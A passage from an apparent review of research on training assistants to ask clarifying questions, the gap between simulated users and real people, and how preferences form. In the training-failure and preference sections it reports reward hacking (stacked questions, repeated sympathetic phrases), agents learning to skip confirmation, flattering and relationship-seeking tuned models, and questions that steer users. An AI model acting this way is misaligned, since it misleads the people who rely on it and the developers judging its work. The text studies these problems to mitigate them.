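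$$\mathrm{IG}_t = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_t, u_t) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_t, \varnothing)$$

In one of their examples, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. Suppose the fixed model assigns the right figure a probability of 40% without the user's reply about the year and 90% with it. Asking which year the user means then scores $\ln(0.9/0.4) \approx 0.81$. Asking why the user needs the figure would probably score close to 0. STaR-GATE uses the same kind of measurement but scores the conversation as a whole, so a useless question can get credit for a good one that follows it.

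CIGAsk also scores the model on whether it asks. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for answering it without asking. It loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request and gets no bonus or penalty for answering one directly. Every request in the training data must therefore be labeled as ambiguous or clear.

On questions about financial tables, with GPT-4o playing the user, a seven-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 0.795 after this training, compared with 0.581 after fine-tuning alone. The fine-tuned model never asked anything, while CIGAsk asked questions about 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. Only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of 1,000 requests, CIGAsk would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. About 61% of the requests it asked about would therefore have needed no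 question.

CIGAsk requires the correct answer. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards a question if the user's reply changes what the model does next. It calculates the probability of the model's next message with the user's reply, then replaces the reply with "No information found" and calculates the probability again. The reward grows with the difference. This is useful early in training, when every attempt at a hard task may fail and the final results can't be used to tell which attempt asked the best questions. InfoPO gives more weight to the final results as they begin to differ between attempts.

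Across tests including travel planning and writing code with a user, InfoPO did 14–16% better than methods that used only a group's final results. Its reward has a weakness, because a reply can change the model's next message without improving it. If the cook says her favourite colour is green and the model then suggests pesto, the question about colour earns a reward. Kong and colleagues report that high rewards mostly went to relevant exchanges, and the final results should correct some of the errors.

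Most of these experiments trained models with seven or eight billion parameters, much smaller than the models behind commercial assistants. Size seems to help. The three-billion-parameter version of CIGAsk asked questions on 54% of the ambiguous requests, compared with 87% for the larger version, and on only slightly fewer of the clear ones. But a larger model also starts with better questions and may have less to gain. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic conversations, and its score fell from 0.51 to 0.47. They trained it by imitation, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning would do for a model of that size.

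### What can go wrong in training

A model rewarded for asking questions may never stop, and one solution is to penalize each question. *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026) describes an assistant that finds out what someone wants from a research report before the work begins. The assistant earns up to 1 point for covering the user's hidden needs and loses 0.04 for each question. It loses another 0.08 for repeating a question or for putting several into one message, and it also receives a penalty for failing to stop. With these values, a question is worth asking if it increases coverage by more than four percentage points.

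An assistant can also learn some preferences by paying attention instead of asking. In *PB-GRPO*, Claude Sonnet 4 plays a user who reveals a hidden preference only through tone, choice of topics and reactions, and the assistant has up to eight rounds to adapt. A person who needs patient listening may show it in her first two messages, and asking her whether she wants advice or sympathy could seem cold.

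Training can also make a model ask too little. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports that agents trained with simulated users learned to act without confirmation. If the simulated users always give complete instructions, checking with them doesn't increase the agent's reward. The paper warns that skipping confirmation could harm people who describe their needs less fully, who are often the least technically experienced.

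Models can also learn ways of asking that score well but help users little. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model in conversations with simulated users and used a reward model to score its messages. The scores kept rising, but results on a separate evaluation improved at first and then declined. The model had learned, among other habits, to stack several questions in one message and to offer the user a list of options. Both can be good practice in moderation. Stacking questions gets more information per turn, which helps when turns are limited, but a real user who receives five questions at once may answer only the last one.

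*Doctor-R1* (2025), which trained a model to question patients, found something similar early in training. The model repeated sympathetic phrases to raise its empathy score while giving little information. The developers adjusted the weights and penalties in the reward. They also read about 50 high-scoring conversations a day, which is a good safeguard because a conversation that exploits the reward will usually score high.

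A model that asks good questions may still ignore the reply. In TO-GATE, the questions kept improving after the second round of training, but the final answers did not. When Zhang and colleagues merged the model that asked and the model that answered into one, F1 fell from 32.8 to 28.7 for Llama 2 and by about two points for the other models. Developers who score only the questions would miss these problems, so they also need to check the final answer, including whether it contains anything the user never said.

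Finally, the Questioner may learn the habits of the model that plays the user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) tested this by training two agents with the same simulated user at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is. At 0.1 the user phrased things in much the same way every time, and at 1.0 its phrasing varied. The agent trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner. But its performance dropped when different models played the user in the test, while the other agent kept its performance, which suggests that the first agent's rising reward came partly from adapting to the user it trained with.

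Developers can reduce this problem by varying the simulated user's wording, training with several models as the user, and testing with a model not used in training. For example, Zhang and colleagues used a small fine-tuned model as the user in training and GPT-4 in the test. But such a test can detect a Questioner's reliance on a simulated user's habits only if those habits differ between models. If every simulated user keeps answering whatever it is asked, a Questioner that relies on this will still pass the test.

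## How simulated users differ from the people they stand for

Researchers can find the habits that all simulated users share only by giving the same questions or tasks to real people and to models playing them. Several large comparisons now exist, and simulated users do much better in some than in others. They often get the overall result of a survey roughly right, but they are worse at predicting what a particular person will choose. In conversation, they are wordier, politer and more alike than real people.

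### Simulations built from long interviews

Simulations work best when the model knows a lot about the person it is playing. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. It asked about their life stories and their views on social issues, and made up follow-up questions as it went. The average transcript is about 6,500 words long, whereas Zara's persona is under ten sentences.

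The participants also answered 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. They gave the same answer both times on 79.5% of the questions, so a simulation that matched 79.5% of someone's answers would be about as reliable as the person herself. In the current version of the paper, Claude Opus 5.5 simulated each participant without seeing the answer it had to predict.

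| Basis for the prediction | Answers that matched the person's |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample, every time | 59.3% |
| A short self-description by the person | 59.7% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The short paragraphs that real people wrote about themselves are the closest thing here to the personas developers use in training, but they predicted those people's answers no better than using no information about them. Demographic details hardly helped either. In a test with 200 participants, the answers of a model given only those details matched the participant's 61% of the time, but matched those of a model given no information about the participant 75% of the time.

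The interviews helped because they contained the answers to about one in ten questions and gave the model some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Accuracy was still 67.1% after the researchers deleted 80% of each transcript at random, so much of the benefit remained. Fine-tuning a smaller open model on other participants' data, including their answers to the questions it had to predict, raised accuracy to 75.2%.

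The 2024 version of the paper reported 85% for simulations based on interviews. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, that figure is relative to how well participants reproduced their own answers, so it isn't directly comparable with 69.4%. On the same kind of scale, the new result for interviews plus surveys is about $72.8/79.5 \approx 92\%$.

This is the best case for simulation, and a fairly affordable one. The researchers paid each participant \$60, so replacing STaR-GATE's 110 invented characters with interviewed people would cost about \$6,600 in payments. But knowing someone's opinions doesn't always reveal how she will act. When participants played economic games for real money, simulations based on interviews and surveys were no more accurate than those based on demographic details. The simulated answers also varied less than people's, even when the simulations used all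 the information. Answering a survey question is also much simpler than holding a conversation.

### Right about the total, wrong about the person

Simulated panels can come close to overall survey results without interviews. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that can run on a laptop. On opinion surveys of a kind it had seen in training, about 6% of the simulated respondents would have to change their answers to match the real percentages. On new questions, Claude Opus 5.5, after seeing a few examples, did better than the system, with an error of about 3%. In Nielsen Norman Group's *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents*, AI-generated answers led to the same conclusion as a survey of 604 people.

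Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found larger errors when it compared its own surveys with AI respondents that had detailed profiles (*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, 2026). Over nearly 300 questions, the AI results were off by an average of 12 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6 played the respondents, 46% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, compared with 34% of real adults, and 3% had heard a lot about data centres, compared with 25%. Many of the questions concerned events in early 2026, which the model may have known little about. Tastes in food change more slowly, so a panel might do better on them. But the errors were hard to predict. The questions on which GPT-5.1 came within five points only partly overlapped with Claude's (Pew Research Center, *Appendix B*, 2026).

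Even a perfect total may hide many individual errors. Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer recipe A and 40 prefer recipe B, and a simulator assigns A to 60 of them at random. The overall share is exactly right. But a user who prefers A has only a 60% chance of getting A, and a user who prefers B has a 40% chance of getting B, so the expected share of correct matches is

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

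If 60 of 100 people prefer A and the other 40 prefer B, a simulator that predicted A for everyone would match 60 people but badly overstate how many prefer A. Another simulator could get the totals right and match as few as 20 people, by assigning A to all 40 who prefer B and to only 20 of those who prefer A.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that models could closely match a survey's overall results without predicting individuals' answers any better than a simple lookup table. They gave four models people's demographic details and tested them on ten questions from the American General Social Survey and sixteen from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. When asked for percentages instead of a single answer, the models came very close to the real overall results on the American questions. For each person, the table gave the most common answer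 among real people with the same demographics. It was right 59% of the time on the American questions, and the best model only tied with it. On the World Values Survey questions, the table was right about 39% of the time and the models 17–28%.

Chen and colleagues tested only short demographic profiles, and Park's results suggest that such profiles predict individuals poorly. A developer who already has survey data could therefore save effort by using the lookup table.

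### Exaggerated differences between groups

The models in Chen and colleagues' tests also exaggerated how much people's backgrounds determine their opinions. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained up to 67% in the simulated answers. The models made differences between groups two to four times as large as they really are, and the larger models did no better than the smallest.

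Nielsen Norman Group found that its simulated respondents gave far fewer distinct answers than people did. Simulated users can have this problem and still exaggerate the differences between groups. If every simulated person gives the typical answer for her group, most of the variety within groups disappears, while the differences between groups remain.

Suppose 12% of users in their twenties and 6% of users in their sixties are vegetarian, but a simulator makes these figures 18% and 0%. If the two groups are equally large, 9% of users are vegetarian either way, so checking the overall figure would not reveal the error. But a Questioner that practises on these simulated users can learn not to ask people in their sixties about diet, and real vegetarians of that age would then get meat lasagne.

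### The same experiment with people and with GPT-4o

Surveys don't test whether a simulated user can judge an assistant after talking to it. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this by running one experiment twice, first with people and then with GPT-4o playing each of them. The people had taken part in an earlier project called PRISM, in which 1,500 participants described themselves and rated language models. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, came back and compared four versions of Llama, an open model from Meta:

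- the ordinary version;
- one that the researchers had fine-tuned on the pooled ratings of all PRISM participants;
- one that they had also adapted to the individual participant's own ratings;
- one with a description of the participant in its prompt.

Each participant had four sessions, one each on any topic they liked, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. In each session they talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes, without knowing which was which. Then they ranked the models and rated each from 0 to 100. On the whole, people liked the individually adapted model best and the pooled one almost as much. The ordinary version came third and the one with a description in its prompt came last.

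GPT-4o played each participant based on their demographic details, stated values and description of how they wanted an AI to behave. In the easier test, it read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the models. In the harder test, it had its own conversations with the models before ranking them. The comparison covers 1,855 sessions with 497 people.

When the researchers combined all the rankings into one popularity score for each model, the scores from GPT-4o's rankings correlated almost perfectly with those from people's rankings (0.99 in the easier test and 0.98 in the harder one). These correlations rest on only four models, though, and in the easier test GPT-4o put the pooled model ahead of the individually adapted one. The gap between those two models was small among people as well, but that comparison mattered most for deciding whether individual adaptation is worthwhile.

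To compare individual rankings, Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's tau. Four models form six pairs. If $C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}$$

Suppose a participant ranks the models A, B, C, D and GPT-4o ranks them B, A, C, D. They agree on the order of five of the six pairs and disagree only about A and B, so $\tau = (5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random rankings average 0.

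| Compared with the person's ranking | Average tau | Pairs in the same order (approx.) | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o after reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| Ranking based on the person's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |

The last row shows how consistent people were with themselves. They rated and ranked the same conversations within minutes, yet their ratings and rankings disagreed on about a fifth of the pairs. GPT-4o did better than chance but fell well short of this level. In the harder test, it identified people's favourites about as often as always guessing the individually adapted model might have. People chose that model in 31.8% of sessions after seeing one reply from each model, although their final rankings may have differed.

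A ceiling of 0.57 is fair for the easier test, where GPT-4o judged the same conversations as the person, but it is probably too high for the harder test. The same person might well rank the models differently after four new conversations, and the experiment didn't measure by how much.

The totals were so much better than the individual rankings partly because GPT-4o favoured whichever model came first. In the harder test, it ranked the first model best in 44.9% of sessions and the last model best in 7.2%. People chose the first 24.1% of the time and the last 28.6%. The researchers had randomised the order of the models, so each one benefited equally often and the bias largely cancelled out in the totals, but it distorted many of the individual rankings.

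Kirk and colleagues tested one model, now old, with the kind of simple prompts most researchers use. They present the results as evidence about that common practice, not about the best that simulation can do. Park's results suggest more information about each person would help, but nobody has repeated PRISM-X with two-hour interviews and a newer model.

Low agreement between simulated users and the individuals they represent also matters more for some purposes than for others. A developer testing whether a personalised assistant suits its actual users needs simulations that agree with those users. An invented persona has no real counterpart to agree with, so in training the simulated user needs to react to a question as a person with the same wishes would.

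### How simulated users talk

GPT-4o didn't react much like the participants it was playing. Kirk and colleagues had another model score the users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits:

| Trait of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o playing them |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and easy agreement | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the assistant as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.54 | 3.93 |
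| Repeating the wording of the profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Natural, informal writing | 7.28 | 2.27 |

Volunteered information probably does the most harm to a model that is learning to ask, because it makes a bad question look as good as a useful one. Kirk and colleagues also found that the Llama models, taken together, wrote more specific replies to simulated users than to people, possibly because the simulated users had told them more.

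Simulated users can also flatter the assistant, which removes another signal the Questioner could learn from. Ninety per cent of real users got the lowest possible score for flattery, whereas GPT-4o, playing the user, routinely praised and agreed with the assistant. If the reward depends partly on how satisfied the user seems, a Questioner trained with such a simulated user can ask five tedious questions without lowering its reward.

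A simulated user who repeats the persona's wording could distort the reward in methods like STaR-GATE, where the Oracle writes the gold response from the same persona. For example, if the persona includes the phrase "finds calm in sailing" and the simulated user copies it into her reply, a gold response about sailing is likely to become more probable, whatever the Questioner asked. The Questioner also gets little practice with the vague or incomplete answers that people give in their own words. A real cook might reply "not really, just the usual stuff", and the Questioner would have to decide whether to ask again.

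The bias towards the first option could affect questions that offer a choice. If the assistant asks whether the user would like lasagne or penne, the simulated user may lean towards lasagne because the assistant mentioned it first. A Questioner might then learn to put its own best guess first and treat the answer as confirmation. The bias is likely to be weaker when the persona determines the answer, as it would for a vegetarian, than when GPT-4o has to compare four long conversations.

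Simulated users also brought up a narrower range of topics. When the topic was open, GPT-4o often talked about remote work, universal basic income and work–life balance. People raised abortion, immigration to the UK, the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and events more recent than GPT-4o's training data. Simulated users differed from one another far less than people did, especially when they talked about their emotional wellbeing. A Questioner trained on them could become good at asking about stress at work but remain bad at questioning someone with an unusual problem. STaR-GATE partly avoids this problem by taking its requests from an existing dataset, though the simulated user still makes up the replies.

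The differences can also change how a conversation develops. When people used flattery, the model tended to be more flattering in its next message, and flattery from the model drew more flattery from people. When GPT-4o played the user, its flattery predicted less flattery from the model. A method that scores whole conversations teaches a model what each message is likely to lead to, so if simulated users react unrealistically, the model learns to expect the wrong reactions. This is probably a smaller problem in STaR-GATE's conversations of one to three turns than in longer ones.

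### Easier customers

The customer-service study mentioned earlier, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, also compared simulated users with people. The researchers recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and shop tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order, with three people doing each task. Thirty-one models then played the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

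The agent's success rate was 63.6% with people and 77.8% with the easiest simulated users, so it failed 39% less often with the simulated users, largely because they were helpful. A person might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, whereas a simulated customer might start with her full name, email address, order number and purchase date.

The simulated customers also wrote differently. GPT-4o's messages were less often short (1%, compared with 29% of people's) and more often polite (49%, compared with 15%). GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, even when its instructions were clear. A Questioner that practises with it might learn to double-check things that a real customer is sure about. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulated users tended to try another approach. The researchers counted these behaviours by matching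 words and phrases, so the percentages are approximate.

A simulated user can make the task harder without being more realistic. Four of the models were specially trained to behave like users or to sound human, and the agent did worse with all four than with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. One of the four models sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

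After reading the same conversations, GPT-5.1 also rated the agent as much more human-like than the customers did, and overestimated how willing the customers would be to use it again. The success rates come from software that checks whether the shop's or airline's records ended up in the expected state, so they don't measure satisfaction. The human customers judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and judged about a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

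The researchers tried to make GPT-5-mini a more realistic simulator by telling it how people behave, using a prompt based on their findings. On 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The best of the 31 models scored 76.0, and groups of people scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with one another.

The people in this study were also playing a role. Their instructions told them what the customer wanted, so the results are better evidence of how people pass on information than of how they discover or explain their own preferences.

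### Twenty-four simulators on coding and writing

Real conversations with a chatbot avoid that problem because the users had their own reasons for starting them. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,000 such conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, all from a public collection. A language model summarised each user's goal. The researchers gave these goals to 24 simulators, which then had their own conversations with an assistant.

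The researchers compared users' behaviour rather than their subject matter. They had a model describe how each user acted, such as how they made requests, gave background information and responded to the assistant. Software then sorted the descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour. If 3% of real users but only 0.1% of simulated ones fall into a group that gives short, blunt orders, the simulator produces too little of that behaviour. The researchers combined the differences across all groups into one number, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when each group contains the same share of real and simulated users.

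Comparing real users with other real users who had similar goals gave a baseline of 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The lowest figure for any simulator was 0.246 for coding, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.411 for writing, from UserLM-8b, a small model trained on messages from real users. The UserLM-8b result may be too favourable, because its training data probably included some of the test conversations. The best general-purpose model for writing was again Gemini, at 0.466.

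Gemini's simulated users captured some of the behaviour that makes real users demanding. In the coding conversations, they asked for alternatives, rejected proposed solutions and pointed out errors about as often as people did. But they failed to reproduce people's terse, businesslike and commanding messages, and they added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users seldom included. An assistant that learns from them would get useful practice at being corrected, but little at working out what someone wants from a very short message.

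Bigger models weren't consistently better at simulating users. A Llama model with eight billion parameters behaved more like real users than one with 70 billion. In a preliminary test on writing, a small Qwen model was closer to real users before it was trained as an assistant than after, which suggests that assistant training can make a model worse at simulating users.

Training on real users doesn't guarantee a good simulator either, because the result depends on the task. HumanLM-opinion, another small model with special training, scored 0.247 on coding, almost level with Gemini. In the customer-service study it scored only 46.9 out of 100. It may be able to follow a chatbot user's general goal but not keep track of a detailed booking.

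Since different simulators have different gaps, Mehri and colleagues tried combining them by picking one of two models at random to play the user in each conversation. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 lowered the figure for coding from 0.246 to 0.226, closing about 9% of the gap to the real-user baseline. For writing, mixing either of them with UserLM-8b lowered it slightly, from 0.411 to 0.401. Mixing two similar models did not help. For coding, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.297 by itself and 0.346 when mixed with Claude Haiku 4.5.

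Many of the simulators were similar to one another in this way. About 30% of the comparisons between two simulators gave a figure below 0.10, and no simulator came nearly that close to real users. Models from the same family were usually the most alike. Switching models may add hardly any new behaviour, so a developer who trains a Questioner with several models as the user and tests it with another should check how differently those models behave.

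## When people have no settled preference to report

Even if simulated users talked more like people, their preferences would still be written down before the conversation starts, so every question about those preferences would have a right answer. Real people often work out what they want while they are answering, and what they decide can depend on how someone asks.

### The same bets, ranked two ways

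Psychologists call preferences like these constructed. The classic evidence comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They showed 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets that were worth about the same on average. One pair was:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning \$4 and a 1% chance of losing \$1;
- a risky bet, with a 33% chance of winning \$16 and a 67% chance of losing \$2.

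The safe bet is worth $0.99 \times 4 - 0.01 \times 1 = 3.95$ dollars on average, and the risky bet is worth $0.33 \times 16 - 0.67 \times 2 = 3.94$ dollars.

The students first picked which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the 173 students (73%) put a higher price on the risky bet every time they had picked the safe one. Across the six pairs in the main analysis, students picked the safe bet 51% of the time and gave it the higher price 12% of the time.

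The students rated the strength of their preferences between the bets at about 3 on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), whether or not they later reversed them, so they weren't indifferent. Random mistakes don't explain the reversals either. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to fit a model in which each student had one true ranking and made random mistakes in both tasks, and no error rates could produce the results. Random mistakes should have caused about as many reversals in each direction, but students picked the safe bet and priced the risky one higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%.

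The researchers think this happens because people who name a price start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the poor odds. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and pay more attention to the odds. One student in a later experiment said he had considered the odds while choosing but not while setting his price.

Inconsistent answers about preferences can cost people money. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who chose a safe bet over a risky one three times. He priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, but the risky one at 500, then 650, then 550. An experimenter could sell him the risky bet for 550 points, swap it for the safe one, which he preferred, and buy that back for 400. The student would then have neither bet and 150 fewer points.

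Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino and found the same effect. For one pair of bets, 87% of the people who chose the safe bet asked a higher price for the risky one, according to Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding but reproduced it. Later experiments eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent. Users of an assistant seldom get that kind of practice.

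Reversals also occur outside gambling. In another experiment that Slovic describes, people compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When they had to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. An assistant could have the same problem with meal plans. If it asks a cook to choose between a healthy plan and a cheap one, she may choose the healthy one, but if it asks how much extra she would pay for healthier food, her answer may imply that she prefers the cheap one.

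Slovic applies this view mainly to choices that are important, complex or unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery. A vegetarian already knows her diet when an assistant asks about it, but she may well come up with an answer on the spot when asked how adventurous she wants her cooking to be.

### Stable wishes and noisy judgements

PRISM-X, the experiment in which 530 people compared four versions of the Llama model, has evidence on both general wishes and particular judgements. Kirk and colleagues showed each participant a statement the participant had written about 22 months earlier, describing how they wanted an AI to behave. 92% agreed that the statement still represented their preferences, even though the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32% in that time, giving many of them reason to change their minds.

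It is easy to agree with something you wrote yourself. When the researchers invited participants to edit their statements, 46.8% did. Most edits were small, and participants who made any changed about 120 characters on average. Some only corrected spelling, while others added exceptions to a rule or limited it to certain situations. The researchers also sorted the wishes into 20 themes, and only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42% of participants to 50%. However, participants started from their old text, so the new statements would resemble the old ones anyway.

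Judgements about particular models were less consistent. Participants ranked the four models, rated them and said how much they would pay for each. Within a session, different measures agreed on the favourite about 65% of the time, compared with a chance rate that Kirk and colleagues put at about 17%. Stated preferences matched behaviour only 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% for two random picks from four models. The behavioural measures were which model participants wrote to first after seeing the opening replies, and how many messages and how much text they sent to each.

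Noisy ratings and ambiguous behaviour explain some of this disagreement. The best and worst models were only about 9 points apart in average rating, while individual ratings typically differed by about 22 points from what the person, topic and model would predict, so a small change in mood or topic could change someone's favourite. A participant may also write more to a model either because she enjoys talking to it or because she has to keep clarifying what she meant. The low match is a good reason not to treat the amount people write as a measure of what they like, but it doesn't show that they had no favourite.

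The results suggest that people's general wishes are fairly stable while their judgments of particular outputs are noisy. They don't prove it, because agreeing with an old statement is easier than picking the same favourite twice from four similar models. In a fairer comparison, people would write new statements without seeing the old ones.

An assistant can reduce random noise by repeating a question and taking the majority answer, but repetition doesn't help when the form of the question causes the error. The student who named three prices for the risky bet priced it above the safe one every time. To detect this kind of error, an assistant has to ask differently, for example by following a choice between two meal plans with a question about budget.

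### What people approve of at the moment

Satisfying people's immediate preferences could be bad for them, even if they reported those preferences perfectly. In PRISM-X, participants liked the two models fine-tuned on people's ratings best. A model judge also scored these models higher than the other two for flattery, by 0.50 points on a 1–10 scale, and for relationship-seeking, by 0.63 points. A relationship-seeking model might claim shared experiences or present itself as a friend. The fine-tuned models were also 0.46 points more specific, which is a real improvement.

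Participants rated all three traits more highly, even after the researchers allowed for the length of the replies. Multiplying each increase by its link with ratings gives a rough idea of how much it contributed:

| Trait | Increase after tuning | Rating points per point of the trait | Approximate contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 points |
| Flattery | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 points |
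| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 points |

Flattery and friendliness together account for almost as much as specificity. These are correlations, so people may have rated the replies highly for some related reason. But training on ratings encourages whatever correlates with high ratings, and a developer who looks only at the totals can't tell whether the model gives better advice or is just more pleasant. The effect can grow if the developer trains the tuned model on new ratings of its own replies.

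Some participants had asked in writing for an AI that doesn't pretend to be a person. They may not be the same people who rewarded relationship-seeking, but the two findings show how a general wish and an immediate reaction can conflict.

Each conversation lasted only minutes, so the study can't show what happens to people who use such a model for months. Kirk and colleagues cite other research that links flattering AI to less prosocial behaviour, and repeated use of relationship-seeking AI to emotional attachment. Useful questions can be unwelcome, which is a risk for a model that learns to ask them. Someone who says he wants to quit his job and open a restaurant might give a higher rating to an assistant that admires his courage than to one that asks how long his savings would last.

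### Whether preferences are the right target

Some critics think that preferences are the wrong target for developers altogether. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a preference is only an ordering of options, which people build from values such as health, honesty or beauty. The ordering doesn't include the reasons behind it. If a cook chooses lentils over beef, an assistant that records only her choice can't tell whether she would accept fish, because that depends on whether she was thinking about animals, her heart or her budget.

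Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values have no common scale. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone might prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, an extra \$100 for moving should settle the matter, and for most people it wouldn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap. A reward function can't represent it, because it gives each option a number, so either the two options are equal or one is better. If a developer makes the person pick one anyway, the Bradley-Terry model will treat the choice as evidence that the option has a higher reward.

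They propose instead to align a system with standards that suit its role. A general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant would do, and the people it affects should negotiate and agree on what that means. A good assistant might ask the would-be restaurant owner about his savings even though he would rather not discuss them.

The best reply is that preferences can still be the target if developers aim for what someone would want after thinking it over with the relevant facts, and treat their current answers as imperfect evidence of that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for part of this reply. They favour models of human decisions that link preferences to how people would act if they were more thoughtful and informed, and they accept that learning a reward can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value off against another. Choosing a recipe is usually such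 a task. Role-based standards don't remove the need to ask, since a good assistant still has to find out that the cook is vegetarian.

A weakness of this reply is that nobody can observe what a person would want after ideal reflection, so an assistant that claims to know could use the claim to overrule them. This hardly matters for diet, price and cooking time, because what people say is close to what they would say on reflection. The objection is much stronger for careers, relationships and medical treatment, where an assistant needs some standard of good advice in addition to the user's answers.

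### Questions that inform and questions that steer

If people form preferences while they answer, the assistant's questions help shape them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system can satisfy people's expressed preferences either by respecting their choices or by influencing what they come to want. Measuring satisfaction alone doesn't show which of the two happened.

A question informs a choice when it brings up something the user would consider relevant. "The lamb takes four hours. Do you have that long?" may change her mind by telling her a fact she needs. "Shall we go for the lovely slow-cooked lamb?" pushes her towards the lamb and leaves out the four hours. Many questions are harder to classify. "Would you like something healthy?" makes health seem more important, and few people like to say no.

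One test of a settled preference is whether a user would give the same answer to an equivalent question, with the options in a different order or the drawbacks mentioned first. Another is whether she would stand by her answer after learning how the question had influenced it. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried something like the second test after an experiment in which 14 students played for real winnings. They interviewed 11 students who had reversed their preferences, and explained the inconsistency to them. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after seeing how an experimenter could take their points, and two insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings. But the interviewer became more and more directive with those who resisted, so steering may also have caused some of the changes.

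Every question has some form, so no one can ask about preferences without some influence on the answer. Slovic describes a proposal that people who design surveys on environmental policy should act less like archaeologists, who uncover what is already there, and more like architects, who help to build a defensible answer. He also discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that if patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to construct those preferences, and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. An assistant that helps someone choose between treatments is in a similar position, but its developer may also profit from some of that person's choices.

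Training on fixed personas gives some protection against steering. In STaR-GATE, for example, the gold response exists before the conversation, so persuading the vegetarian to want lasagne doesn't increase the Questioner's reward. That protection disappears if the reward depends on how satisfied the user seems at the end, because the Questioner can then get a higher reward by talking her into whatever is easiest to provide. But a model trained only on fixed personas gets no practice in helping someone who is still making up her mind.

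### Which methods people accept

People generally prefer methods that let them tell the system what they want. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate six ways of personalising an AI on usefulness, comfort and how much control they would keep. On a combined score out of 100, the two methods that rely on people's explicit input averaged 74.2, and the four that infer preferences without it averaged 52.5.

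| What the AI would learn from | Approximate acceptability |
|---|---|
| Instructions the user writes | 76 |
| The user's ratings of its answers | 73 |
| Past conversations | 64 |
| Demographic details | 61 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements, using a camera | 36 |

The average for inference is low mainly because of the last two methods. People were more open to an assistant that learns from past conversations. They rated this about 71 for usefulness but only 58 for control.

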